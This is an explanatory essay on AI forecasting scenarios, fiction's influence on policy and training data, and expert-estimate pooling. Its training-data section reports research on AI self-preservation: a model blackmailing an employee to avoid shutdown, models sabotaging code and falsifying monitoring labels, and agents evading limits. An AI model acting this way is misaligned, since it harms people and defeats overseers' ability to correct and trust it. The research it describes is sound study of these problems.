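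The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved the forecast dates slightly earlier and made clear that they assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier material had implied that the forecasts allowed for delays such as government intervention, but some of the authors had not allowed for them. A reader who thinks governments may step in should therefore expect later dates than those forecast.

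### Marking the early chapters

A story with dates can be checked against events. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in the story. *AI 2027* had predicted that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The story also put the fictional company OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the real leading company was at most two months ahead.

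If everything moves at 65% of the predicted pace, an event predicted for the end of 2026, 20 months after publication, would take 20/0.65, or about 31 months, and happen in late 2027.

By August the authors estimated the pace at 70–90%. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, so part of the improvement may come from changing which predictions they counted. They judged the section on programming in early 2026 very accurate, but counted the next section, in which China merges its AI projects into one national effort, as a miss. Their largest numerical error was expecting the public to become much more concerned about AI. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so others can regrade them.

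The accuracy of a scenario's early chapters is weak evidence for its ending. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast up to 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. People who reject the ending also expected many of those trends to continue. Suppose a reader gives the fatal ending a 5% chance. She thinks the early chapters had a 60% chance of being this accurate if the world is heading for that ending, and a 45% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so her estimate rises only to about 6.6%.

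### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism concerns the calculation behind the date. In titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger, who works as a computational physicist, went through the team's code. One of their methods extends METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can usually complete. The authors gave about a 40% chance to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. All the doublings that could ever happen therefore take

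4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

In the model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's median date for a superhuman programmer moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still in 2026.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 20%, after 22.5 months. The original model used exactly 10%, with no range of uncertainty and little justification. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the data. On these curves, the superhuman programmer arrives in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never.

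Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix several, including a graph that did not match the model. They replied that some important factors have no good data, so forecasters have to use judgement, and that nobody had published a better model. They first said the criticism would not change their overall median much, but later conceded that it might. By July 2025 Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

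One reader of the exchange suggested treating the model as a check on the forecasters' general view of AI, not as the source of that view. This seems right. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030 when the model gave December 2028, because he expected the model to contain undiscovered errors. The date is best read as the judgement of well-informed people with good forecasting records, not as a measurement.

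### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo had already written a similar story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. It goes year by year to 2026, so its predictions can now be checked. *AI 2027* lists four that were correct: models that reason in written steps, the use of more computing power to answer a question, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. He made all of them more than a year before ChatGPT. The export controls were a political decision, so nobody could have predicted them just by extending a trend.

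His team also says he got many things wrong in the story. For example, he expected machines to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, but Meta's program Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

The list of successes comes from Kokotajlo's own team and does not give a hit rate. *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that presents the newer scenario as the promised sequel, is by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote that scenario. The 2021 story is still decent evidence that Kokotajlo notices technical trends early. It can't show how well he predicts what happens once AI surpasses people, because the story ends in 2026 and his median date for that was 2029 at the time.

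### The Citrini essay and the stock market

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026, is written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and refers to "left tail risks", investors' term for unlikely but heavy losses. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the plot in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Companies replace office workers with AI, spend the savings on more AI and then dismiss more workers, who stop spending and default on their mortgages. By 2028 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%, and unemployment has reached 10.2%.

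The next day the real S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". But investors also had other news to consider, some of which the economist Krugman lists in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*: the Supreme Court had ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had announced new ones, the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States, and people feared an American attack on Iran.

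The market also falls by 1% or more on roughly one trading day in ten. Suppose the other news alone gave that Monday a 25% chance of such a fall, and an influential essay would have raised it to 50%. The fall would then be twice as likely if the essay was influential, so someone who had given the essay a 20% chance of moving the market should raise that to about 33%. A more informative test would compare companies that the essay named, such as DoorDash, with similar companies that it did not, because news about tariffs and Iran should have affected both groups in much the same way.

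Even if the essay caused the entire fall, investors may have come to think its scenario only slightly more likely. If shares would lose 38% in the scenario and otherwise keep their value, an investor who raised her estimate of the scenario's probability by 2.6 percentage points would value shares about 1% lower (0.026 × 38% ≈ 1%). Because investors own trillions of dollars in shares, a small change in their beliefs can cause losses large enough to look like a panic.

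Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight within days. According to Lichtenberg, Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier. This contradicts the essay's claim that such jobs were already collapsing, but is weak evidence about 2028. His economic arguments are more important. If companies replaced office workers very quickly, they would need far more computing power, and its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Cheaper production would also lower prices, leaving consumers with more to spend. For total demand to collapse, Flight argued, wages would have to collapse and the owners of AI would have to spend none of their profits.

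Krugman also rejects the idea of a general slump unless the people and companies who lose from AI are heavily in debt, in which case they might cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of such debt, but the essay's plot depends on it, with defaults on mortgages and on loans to software companies. Workers could also do badly without a crash. The analyst Paul Kedrosky cited the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when Britain's output per person grew while wages stagnated.

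### The panic of 1938

Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938 in the style of a news report. He writes that thousands of Americans panicked, packing churches and fleeing their homes.

Several media historians think newspapers greatly exaggerated this panic. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, writing in Slate in 2013, point out that a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles's play or anything that sounded like it. Far more people were listening to a popular comedy show on another network. Newspapers had been losing advertising to radio, so they had a motive to present radio as irresponsible, and they printed dramatic reports with little checking.

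The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that about 6 million people had heard the play and that more than a million of them were frightened. But his figures relied on a poll taken about six weeks afterwards, when the panic had become famous, and listeners could be frightened without running into the street. Some people certainly did take fright and telephone the police, but the evidence for a mass panic is poor.

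Good-story bias is a reason to be wary of both "radio play terrifies nation" and "blog post sinks market", because each makes a better story than the alternative explanations. Krugman's other comparison holds up better. Americans were anxious about war and the economy in 1938, and investors were anxious in February 2026, so both times a story could have set off existing fears.

### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026), published in mid-June, is closer to a novel. It follows two invented Europeans, an official who cannot get the European Commission to take AI seriously and a founder who gets rich in Silicon Valley. The journalist Tom Chivers turned the researchers' dry scenario into a readable story. Near the end, the United States demands control of ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, and Europe gives in under the threat of losing access to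 computing power.

People in politics were quick to read the story. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, citing the *Guardian*, says that members of the European Parliament had read it and that it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* quotes one member, Nicolás Casares of Spain, commenting on it. These reports show that influential people were discussing the story, but not that any of them changed a decision because of it.

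The authors say the scenario is "not meant to be a prediction" and that they want to shake Europe into action. They recommend looser rules for building data centres, partly in cooperation with American companies. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, reports several objections. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said the story left out European successes, such as a code of practice for large AI models. Zach Meyers, who studies regulation, thought American-owned data centres would give Europe a false sense of security. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute said the story was unfair to portray officials as out of touch.

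Verdi's complaint points to a weakness of forecasts written as fiction. Readers would ask for evidence if an essay claimed that the Commission would ignore every warning until 2031, but when a novel shows officials ignoring the heroine in one scene after another, readers sympathise with her and may not question the claim.

### What writing a story can reveal

Lifland's best argument for the form comes from his team's failure to find a believable way for governments to slow down for more than a few months. They wanted a happy ending that did not depend on solving the technical problem in that time, but every version they tried seemed unrealistic. A story has to show the United States and China agreeing to slow down, a step that a recommendation to "slow down for two years" can leave out. The failure is some evidence that such an agreement would be hard to reach, though it may also reflect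 the limits of three writers' imaginations.

A concrete story also lets critics name the step they reject, as Flight did with the collapse in demand. The AI Futures Project offered prizes for rival scenarios, hoping to start a wider debate. It received fewer good ones than Lifland had hoped, so most readers have seen only one detailed scenario.

The writer of the Gizmodo article, who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios, doubts that disclaimers help. He told his readers not to base decisions on the book, and some of them asked him for advice anyway. He also says that people who write such scenarios choose a terrible ending and work backwards. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they had no particular ending in mind, so this complaint is more relevant to stories written to alarm people. The ending of such a story, like a film's ending, is little evidence of real danger, but the reasons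 given for the events leading up to it can be evidence.

### Tests for reading a scenario

Readers can start by looking for the probability the authors give their story. They also need to know whether a date is a median or a most likely year, and what assumptions about governments it is based on. *AI 2027* comes with forecasts, but many are in side panels and appendices that a reader absorbed in the plot may skip. *Europe 2031* says only that a future like the one it describes is plausible enough "to be taken very seriously", which could mean 2% or 40%.

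Alternative endings are useful if they show what causes the outcomes to differ. In *AI 2027* the plot splits at the committee's vote, which suggests that the decision to slow down saves everyone. But the happier ending also depends on the technical problem being fairly easy, and the researchers have only a few months and can't be sure that their new methods have worked. When a scenario has only one ending, readers can change one assumption and see whether the rest of the plot still follows, much as titotal did with the 10%.

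Early claims are worth checking when they are specific and when people who reject the story would have predicted something else. Better AI programming in 2026 would have surprised few people on either side, whereas a merger of China's AI projects would have been a more distinctive success. Authors should also say beforehand what counts as a miss. *Europe 2031* has Europe losing access to the most advanced American models in 2029. Schaefer notes that the June 2026 order closing Anthropic's newest models to foreigners came within days of the story's release. The story was right about the kind of event but placed it about three years too late. Because its authors had already written that the exact dates were "not the point", nobody can say whether this prediction succeeded.

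## How stories change the technology and the policies they describe

*Europe 2031* aims to push Europe to act, so its writers would presumably be glad if events proved the story wrong. A story that gives little evidence of how large a danger is can still increase or reduce that danger, for example by prompting an official to order a review. Stories about hostile machines can now also influence real machines, because language models learn from text that includes such stories.

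### WarGames and the 1984 directive

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, draws on interviews and documents from Ronald Reagan's presidential library to describe the film's influence on the president. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting on arms talks, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey answered that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

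The documents confirm only part of this. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that Wednesday fits the setting, since he announced changes to the arms talks that day. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), cites the rapid spread of electronics and the ease with which foreign powers, terrorists and criminals could break in. The published text does not mention the film, but officials would be unlikely to cite a film in a presidential directive even if it had influenced them. More importantly, the directive continued programmes begun under an earlier one, PD-24, so the government already had a policy to build on.

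The link between the film and the directive therefore depends largely on what people remember. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, recalls that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether the film's events could happen. He agrees that the president later mentioned the film to members of Congress, but denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. His denial doesn't rule out an influence on computer security.

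Vessey could answer quickly because specialists already knew about the problem. The engineer Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer. Donald Latham, the official who supplied Vessey's answer, knew that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. Ware had also advised the film's writers. When they worried that the military would keep its computers off public telephone lines, he told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware's warning reached the president through the film after officials had neglected it for years. Reagan responded sensibly by asking someone who could find out whether the film's premise was true.

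How much credit the film deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Congress was already considering a computer crime bill in September 1982, as the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records. Suppose the chance of a directive by the end of 1984 was 30% without the film and 60% with it. Out of 100 cases with the film, 60 would produce a directive, and 30 of those would have produced one anyway. If the film never prevented a directive, the chance that it made the difference would be 50%. If officials were already close to issuing a directive, and the chance without the film was 50%, that figure would fall to about 17%.

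The film also drew attention to outside hackers. The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking. But a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that the greatest threat came from people with authorised access, despite the media's focus on hackers. Good-story bias would predict that focus, because a teenage hacker makes a more interesting villain than a dishonest payroll clerk.

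The film also could not help Congress decide who should protect the computers. Reagan's directive gave the job to the NSA. Representative Jack Brooks did not want a spy agency overseeing private computers, and he got a law passed to override the directive.

### The Day After and Reagan's diary

ABC's television film *The Day After* shows a nuclear war destroying Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen a tape at Camp David on 10 October, and wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day that it "left me greatly depressed".

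People often quote those words as evidence that the film changed his mind. But his own reaction, in the same entry, was that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. On 18 November, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" as an argument for continuing his existing policy. In his diary for the day of the broadcast, the only film he mentioned was Errol Flynn's *Robin Hood*.

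The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has a more flattering account. Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War* quotes him as saying in 2023 that the film may have helped prevent a nuclear war. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. An interviewee for the Open University notes that people tend to think Reagan was especially open to the film's influence because he had been an actor.

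Four years is a long time, and Gorbachev did not come to power until 1985. The diary also contains a rival explanation. On 18 November Reagan had what he called a "most sobering" briefing on America's plans for a nuclear attack. The military had been preparing the briefing since he requested it in October 1981, so the film cannot have prompted it. If he did become more anxious to avoid war that autumn, nobody can separate the film's effect from the briefing's. The diary is good evidence that the film upset him, and fairly good evidence that he saw it at the time as a reason to carry on as before.

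### Fiction in AI training data

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developer then trains it further to act as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes stories about machines like HAL 9000, along with news reports and research papers about how AI might deceive people. A model that has learned from this text how "an AI" behaves might then behave that way itself. This would be a self-fulfilling prediction, like a rumour that starts a run on a sound bank.

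Anthropic has a broader theory, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training refines one of them. The company is unsure whether the theory will still hold as later training becomes longer and more intensive.

The best-known case comes from an Anthropic test in which a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in this test.

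Anthropic's accounts differ in how firmly they blame fiction. In a post on X quoted by Euronews (2026), the company said it believed the "original source" was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), says only that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. In its shorter public account, the company blames the pretrained model and gaps in later safety training, and does not name fiction as the cause.

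The evidence best supports this last version. The safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas the model could act on its own in the test. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests it was falling back on general expectations about AIs. But this doesn't show where those expectations came from. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the stories.

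In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to this. They trained four small models, changing only the text about AI. For two models, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. From a third model's training text, they removed most discussion of AI, using a list of terms. They then asked each model to choose between a safe action and a harmful one in thousands of situations. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action, before any training as assistants.

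| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Existing text about AI seems to have made these models worse, since removing it lowered both figures. The extra documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, and none on situations they didn't cover. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so even 51% doesn't show a preference for harm. After identical further training, the model trained on the documents about bad behaviour chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that including bad behaviour early in training may make it easier to remove later.

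This experiment cannot show how much of the effect is due to fiction, because the filter also removed news and research about AI. The added documents also mixed film plots and science fiction with articles and textbook chapters. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. In the test, the models chose between two answers, which is much simpler than acting inside a company's computer system.

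### Whether kinder stories help

Tice and colleagues also tried adding long stories about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These were much less effective than the documents that directly described good behaviour. The researchers suggest that most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and that small models may not connect an AI companion's kindness on a raft with a decision about being shut down. The direct documents also had an advantage because they were more similar to the test questions.

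Anthropic had more success with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs that followed Claude's "constitution", the company's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A larger set of documents about the constitution, which emphasized positive stories, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

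The second result doesn't isolate the effect of the stories. The researchers also don't know which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of the stories to show good "mental health", such as staying calm under criticism, but acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work. The most efficient material they found was a small set of chats, not fiction, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. It worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely imitated the test. Examples that only showed the AI refusing to misbehave reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained its reasons reduced it to about 3%. Stories may help partly because a narrator can give a character's reasons.

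Good results on the blackmail test don't mean the wider problem is solved. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented cases of leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. Few of these cases are dramatic enough for a film, and some may have causes other than stories, such as training that rewards a model for appearing to succeed.

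Forecasters' warnings can end up in training data too. One of Tice and colleagues' test questions, taken from *AI 2027*, was whether an AI designing its successor would make the successor loyal to its developers or to itself. This is a weak reason to stop publishing warnings, since adding examples of AIs behaving well worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and people need the warnings to prepare.

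### Warnings that prevent what they describe

A self-defeating prediction makes itself less likely to come true. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, compares such warnings to the Ghost of Christmas Yet to Come in *A Christmas Carol*, who shows Scrooge a frightening future that he can still avoid. Kirby told MEL Magazine that scientists who advised on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously. A scientist might therefore help make a film about a disaster because she hopes to prevent it, although the advisers' intentions are not evidence that these films made anyone safer.

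The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it is to judge a warning that people heeded. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, and few serious failures occurred when the date arrived. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been mostly hype.

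Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less than the United States, also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs replied that some of these countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that international suppliers had already corrected. Engineers had set the clocks forward on test systems and watched programs fail. Those tests showed that the fault was real, but not that it would have caused the collapse of power grids and banks that some people feared.

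Suppose a woman thought there was a 50% chance that serious failures would have followed without repairs. In a well-prepared country, she might consider a quiet New Year 90% likely if the danger was real and 99% likely if it was exaggerated. A quiet New Year there should lower her estimate only to about 48%. In a country that did little, she might consider a quiet New Year 40% likely if the danger was real and still 99% likely if it was exaggerated, so a quiet New Year there should lower her estimate to about 29%. But if she thinks suppliers' corrections protected that country too, she might raise the 40% to 80%, and her estimate would fall only to about 45%. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much suppliers' corrections protected the unprepared countries.

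### Causes, forecasts and scores

If stories about hostile machines make real machines more hostile, that does not show their writers had foresight, just as starting a bank run with a false rumour does not show skill in reading the bank's accounts. H. G. Wells influenced what Szilard did with his patent, and the Citrini essay may have moved share prices, but neither effect shows that the author could predict events. Anyone estimating the risk from AI should still count the influence of fiction as one possible cause of harm. Experiments on training data can measure that influence, which cannot be judged from the films alone.

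A forecast of harm, like C. P. Snow's warning about nuclear weapons, may go untested because people act on it. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 40% chance if nobody does anything and a 5% chance if people make repairs. People make the repairs, and the disaster doesn't happen. A critic can use that outcome to score only the 5% forecast, because the 40% forecast was for the case where nobody acted.

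Giving a single overall figure doesn't solve this, because publishing the figure can change the risk. Suppose the chance that people make repairs is twice whatever probability she announces. If she announces 40%, there is an 80% chance of repairs, and the true risk falls to 12%. If she announces 10%, there is only a 20% chance of repairs, and the true risk is 33%. The one figure that matches the risk it produces is about 24%:

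0.40 − 0.35 × (2 × 0.235) ≈ 0.235

The 0.35 is the amount by which repairs reduce the risk. The forecaster would be well calibrated if she announced 24%, but everyone would be safer if she announced 40%. A forecaster who cares about the outcome therefore has a reason to exaggerate, which gives her audience a reason to discount what she says.

She can avoid this conflict by publishing both conditional figures, 40% without repairs and 5% with them. But if everyone makes the repairs, the 40% figure remains untested, and someone whose warning was baseless could equally claim that it had saved the world. To give people something to check, she can also predict which smaller failures will occur in systems that nobody repairs.

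## How to weigh the two together

Someone who wants to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe has surveys, arguments and half-remembered films to draw on. She can combine them in seven steps:

1. State the event exactly.
2. Use stories only to list possible routes to it, and add the dull routes that stories leave out.
3. Turn each story into claims that someone can check.
4. Collect expert estimates and pool them.
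5. Give more weight to experts with a relevant record and independent reasons.
6. Allow for the chance that the reasoning is wrong.
7. Report a range, and what would change it.

An AI catastrophe by 2100 is a hard test of this procedure, because there are no past cases to expose a mistake.

### Stating the event

For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, an AI catastrophe is an event that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Other surveys use "catastrophic" far more loosely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The institute's panel gave an AI catastrophe, as defined above, a 0.3% chance by 2030. The MIT list includes fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy, which are unlikely to kill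 800 million people, so the two groups must have had different events in mind.

An exact definition also leaves out some outcomes people care about. A disaster that killed 1.5% of humanity every year for 20 years would kill about a quarter of the people alive at the start, but it would not count because it would never kill more than about 7% in five years. A permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would not count either. Anyone who worries about those outcomes needs a separate estimate for each.

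It can also be hard to say whether AI caused a catastrophe, for example if a government starts a nuclear war after an AI system wrongly reports an incoming attack. Some of the panel's forecasters thought AI would be so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the non-AI routes as separate. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Both figures are worth reporting because the second does not depend on how people assign blame.

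### Routes and claims

A film gives almost no evidence of how likely its plot is, but the plot can still go on a list of possible routes to harm. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes one that has appeared in many stories, in which an AI helps build more powerful versions of itself before people can understand it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, adds less cinematic ones, such as people gradually handing over their decisions to machines.

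| Route | Where it appears | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| A military AI attacks people | *The Terminator* | Whether any government lets AI fire weapons without human approval |
| AIs deceive their developers and release a disease | *AI 2027* | Whether models sabotage safety research in tests |
| AI improves itself faster than people can follow | Axios | How much AI research AI can do unaided |
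| Rivalry over AI leads to a world war | *AI National Security Scenarios* | Whether rival governments agree on any limits |
| AI introduces errors into power or water systems | The institute's panel | How many of these systems rely on the same model |
| People gradually hand over decisions | *AI National Security Scenarios* | Which decisions officials can still reverse |

For the panel's smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, forecasters ranked military systems just below infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking is a good reason to include undramatic causes on the list. It may not hold for the larger event, because a fault that blacks out a city could easily kill 50 people but would have to spread very far to kill 800 million.

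Splitting a story into claims shows which parts matter. The disaster in *The Terminator* requires a government to give a computer control of nuclear weapons, the computer to treat people as a threat, and its operators to fail to stop it, but it doesn't require time travel. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to the claim about operators, because OpenAI's agents got around limits the company had set. It is not evidence that any government will give an AI control of nuclear weapons.

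### Three ways to pool estimates

Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 30%. Their mean is 12% and their median is 5%. A third method multiplies their odds together and takes the cube root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

(1/99 × 5/95 × 30/70)^(1/3) ≈ 0.061

Odds of 0.061 to 1 are a probability of about 5.8%. The three methods differ most in how they treat an extreme answer.

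| Experts' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 5% | 0.3% |

One very worried expert can pull up the mean. One very confident sceptic can pull down the geometric mean, and a single answer of zero makes it zero, whatever the other experts think. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so a crank has little effect on it, but neither does an expert with a good reason to be alarmed. If exactly one of the three experts is right and nobody knows which, the mean is the correct answer.

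The choice is hard to settle by experiment. *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of combining forecasts that 129 research teams had submitted. The test ran for six months in four domains. According to the paper's title, the results challenge "the predictability of wisdom of the crowd forecast aggregation". It would therefore be unwise to trust any one formula to do best on a new question. It is safer to calculate all three and see how far apart they are.

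Choosing good forecasters may matter more than choosing a formula. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with polls that ask forecasters for probabilities. The difference between the two systems was much smaller than the difference between elite forecasters and the rest.

### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts' judgments by testing the experts. They answer both the questions being studied and calibration questions from their own field, to which the researchers know the answers. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high figure, and is 90% sure that the true value lies between the low and the high.

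Over 20 calibration questions, the truth should fall outside an expert's range about twice. An expert who misses ten times is badly overconfident. But she could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Her weight is her statistical accuracy score multiplied by her informativeness score, or zero if her accuracy falls below a cut-off.

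Suppose the expert who said 1% scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, and the one who said 5% scores 0.4 and 2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5 and 0.8, so they get 38% and 62% of the weight. If the expert who said 30% gives very narrow ranges that nearly always miss, she gets no weight. The weighted mean is then about 3.5%, compared with an unweighted mean of 12%. If the 1% and 30% experts swapped scores, the weighted mean would be about 14.6%.

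Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* reviews 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and overall, combinations that used the method's weights were more accurate and more informative than those that weighted experts equally. But testing the weights on the same questions used to set them gives them an unfair advantage. The true answers to the questions that matter are rarely available, so researchers can run a fairer test by setting the weights on some of the calibration questions and scoring them on the rest.

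Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) measured how much different methods reduced prediction errors compared with a plain average of the experts' middle figures. Weighting those figures by performance gave a 43% improvement. Combining the experts' full ranges gave a 29% improvement with equal weights and 58% with performance weights. Performance weights therefore seem to beat equal weights, although equal weights achieved half of the largest improvement without scoring the experts. Cooke is also testing his own method, and good calibration questions take time to write.

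For AI catastrophe, the calibration questions could cover test scores, company revenues or the number of serious incidents. Giving more weight to the forecasters who answer them accurately would probably change the average estimate very little, because in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100.

Checking whether the answers are independent could matter more. Suppose three colleagues of the expert who said 30% adopt her figure without examining it. Adding their answers raises the mean from 12% to 21% and the median from 5% to 30%. Even a median doesn't protect against copying, so people who rely on the same argument should count as closer to one opinion.

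### Working out an estimate for AI

The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. If rapid progress has a 25% chance, the overall estimate is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

The 25% is only an assumption. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups about slow, moderate and rapid progress for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14.0% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Using those figures instead of 25% would reduce the total from 4% to between 3.0% and 3.4%. METR (2025) reports forecasts of a related event, a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Experts gave it a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%, which would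 make the total 3.6% or 2.6%.

These forecasts are already old. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* quotes the slow scenario, in which AI systems in 2030 "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". That description is hard to reconcile with the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. The scenarios also cover robots and household tasks, where progress may be slower, so mathematics alone doesn't settle which scenario fits best. But anyone making the estimate now has good reason to give slow progress less weight than forecasters did a year ago.

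The table shows how the result changes with two of the inputs, keeping the risk under slow progress at 2%.

| Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid is 5% | Risk if rapid is 10% | Risk if rapid is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |

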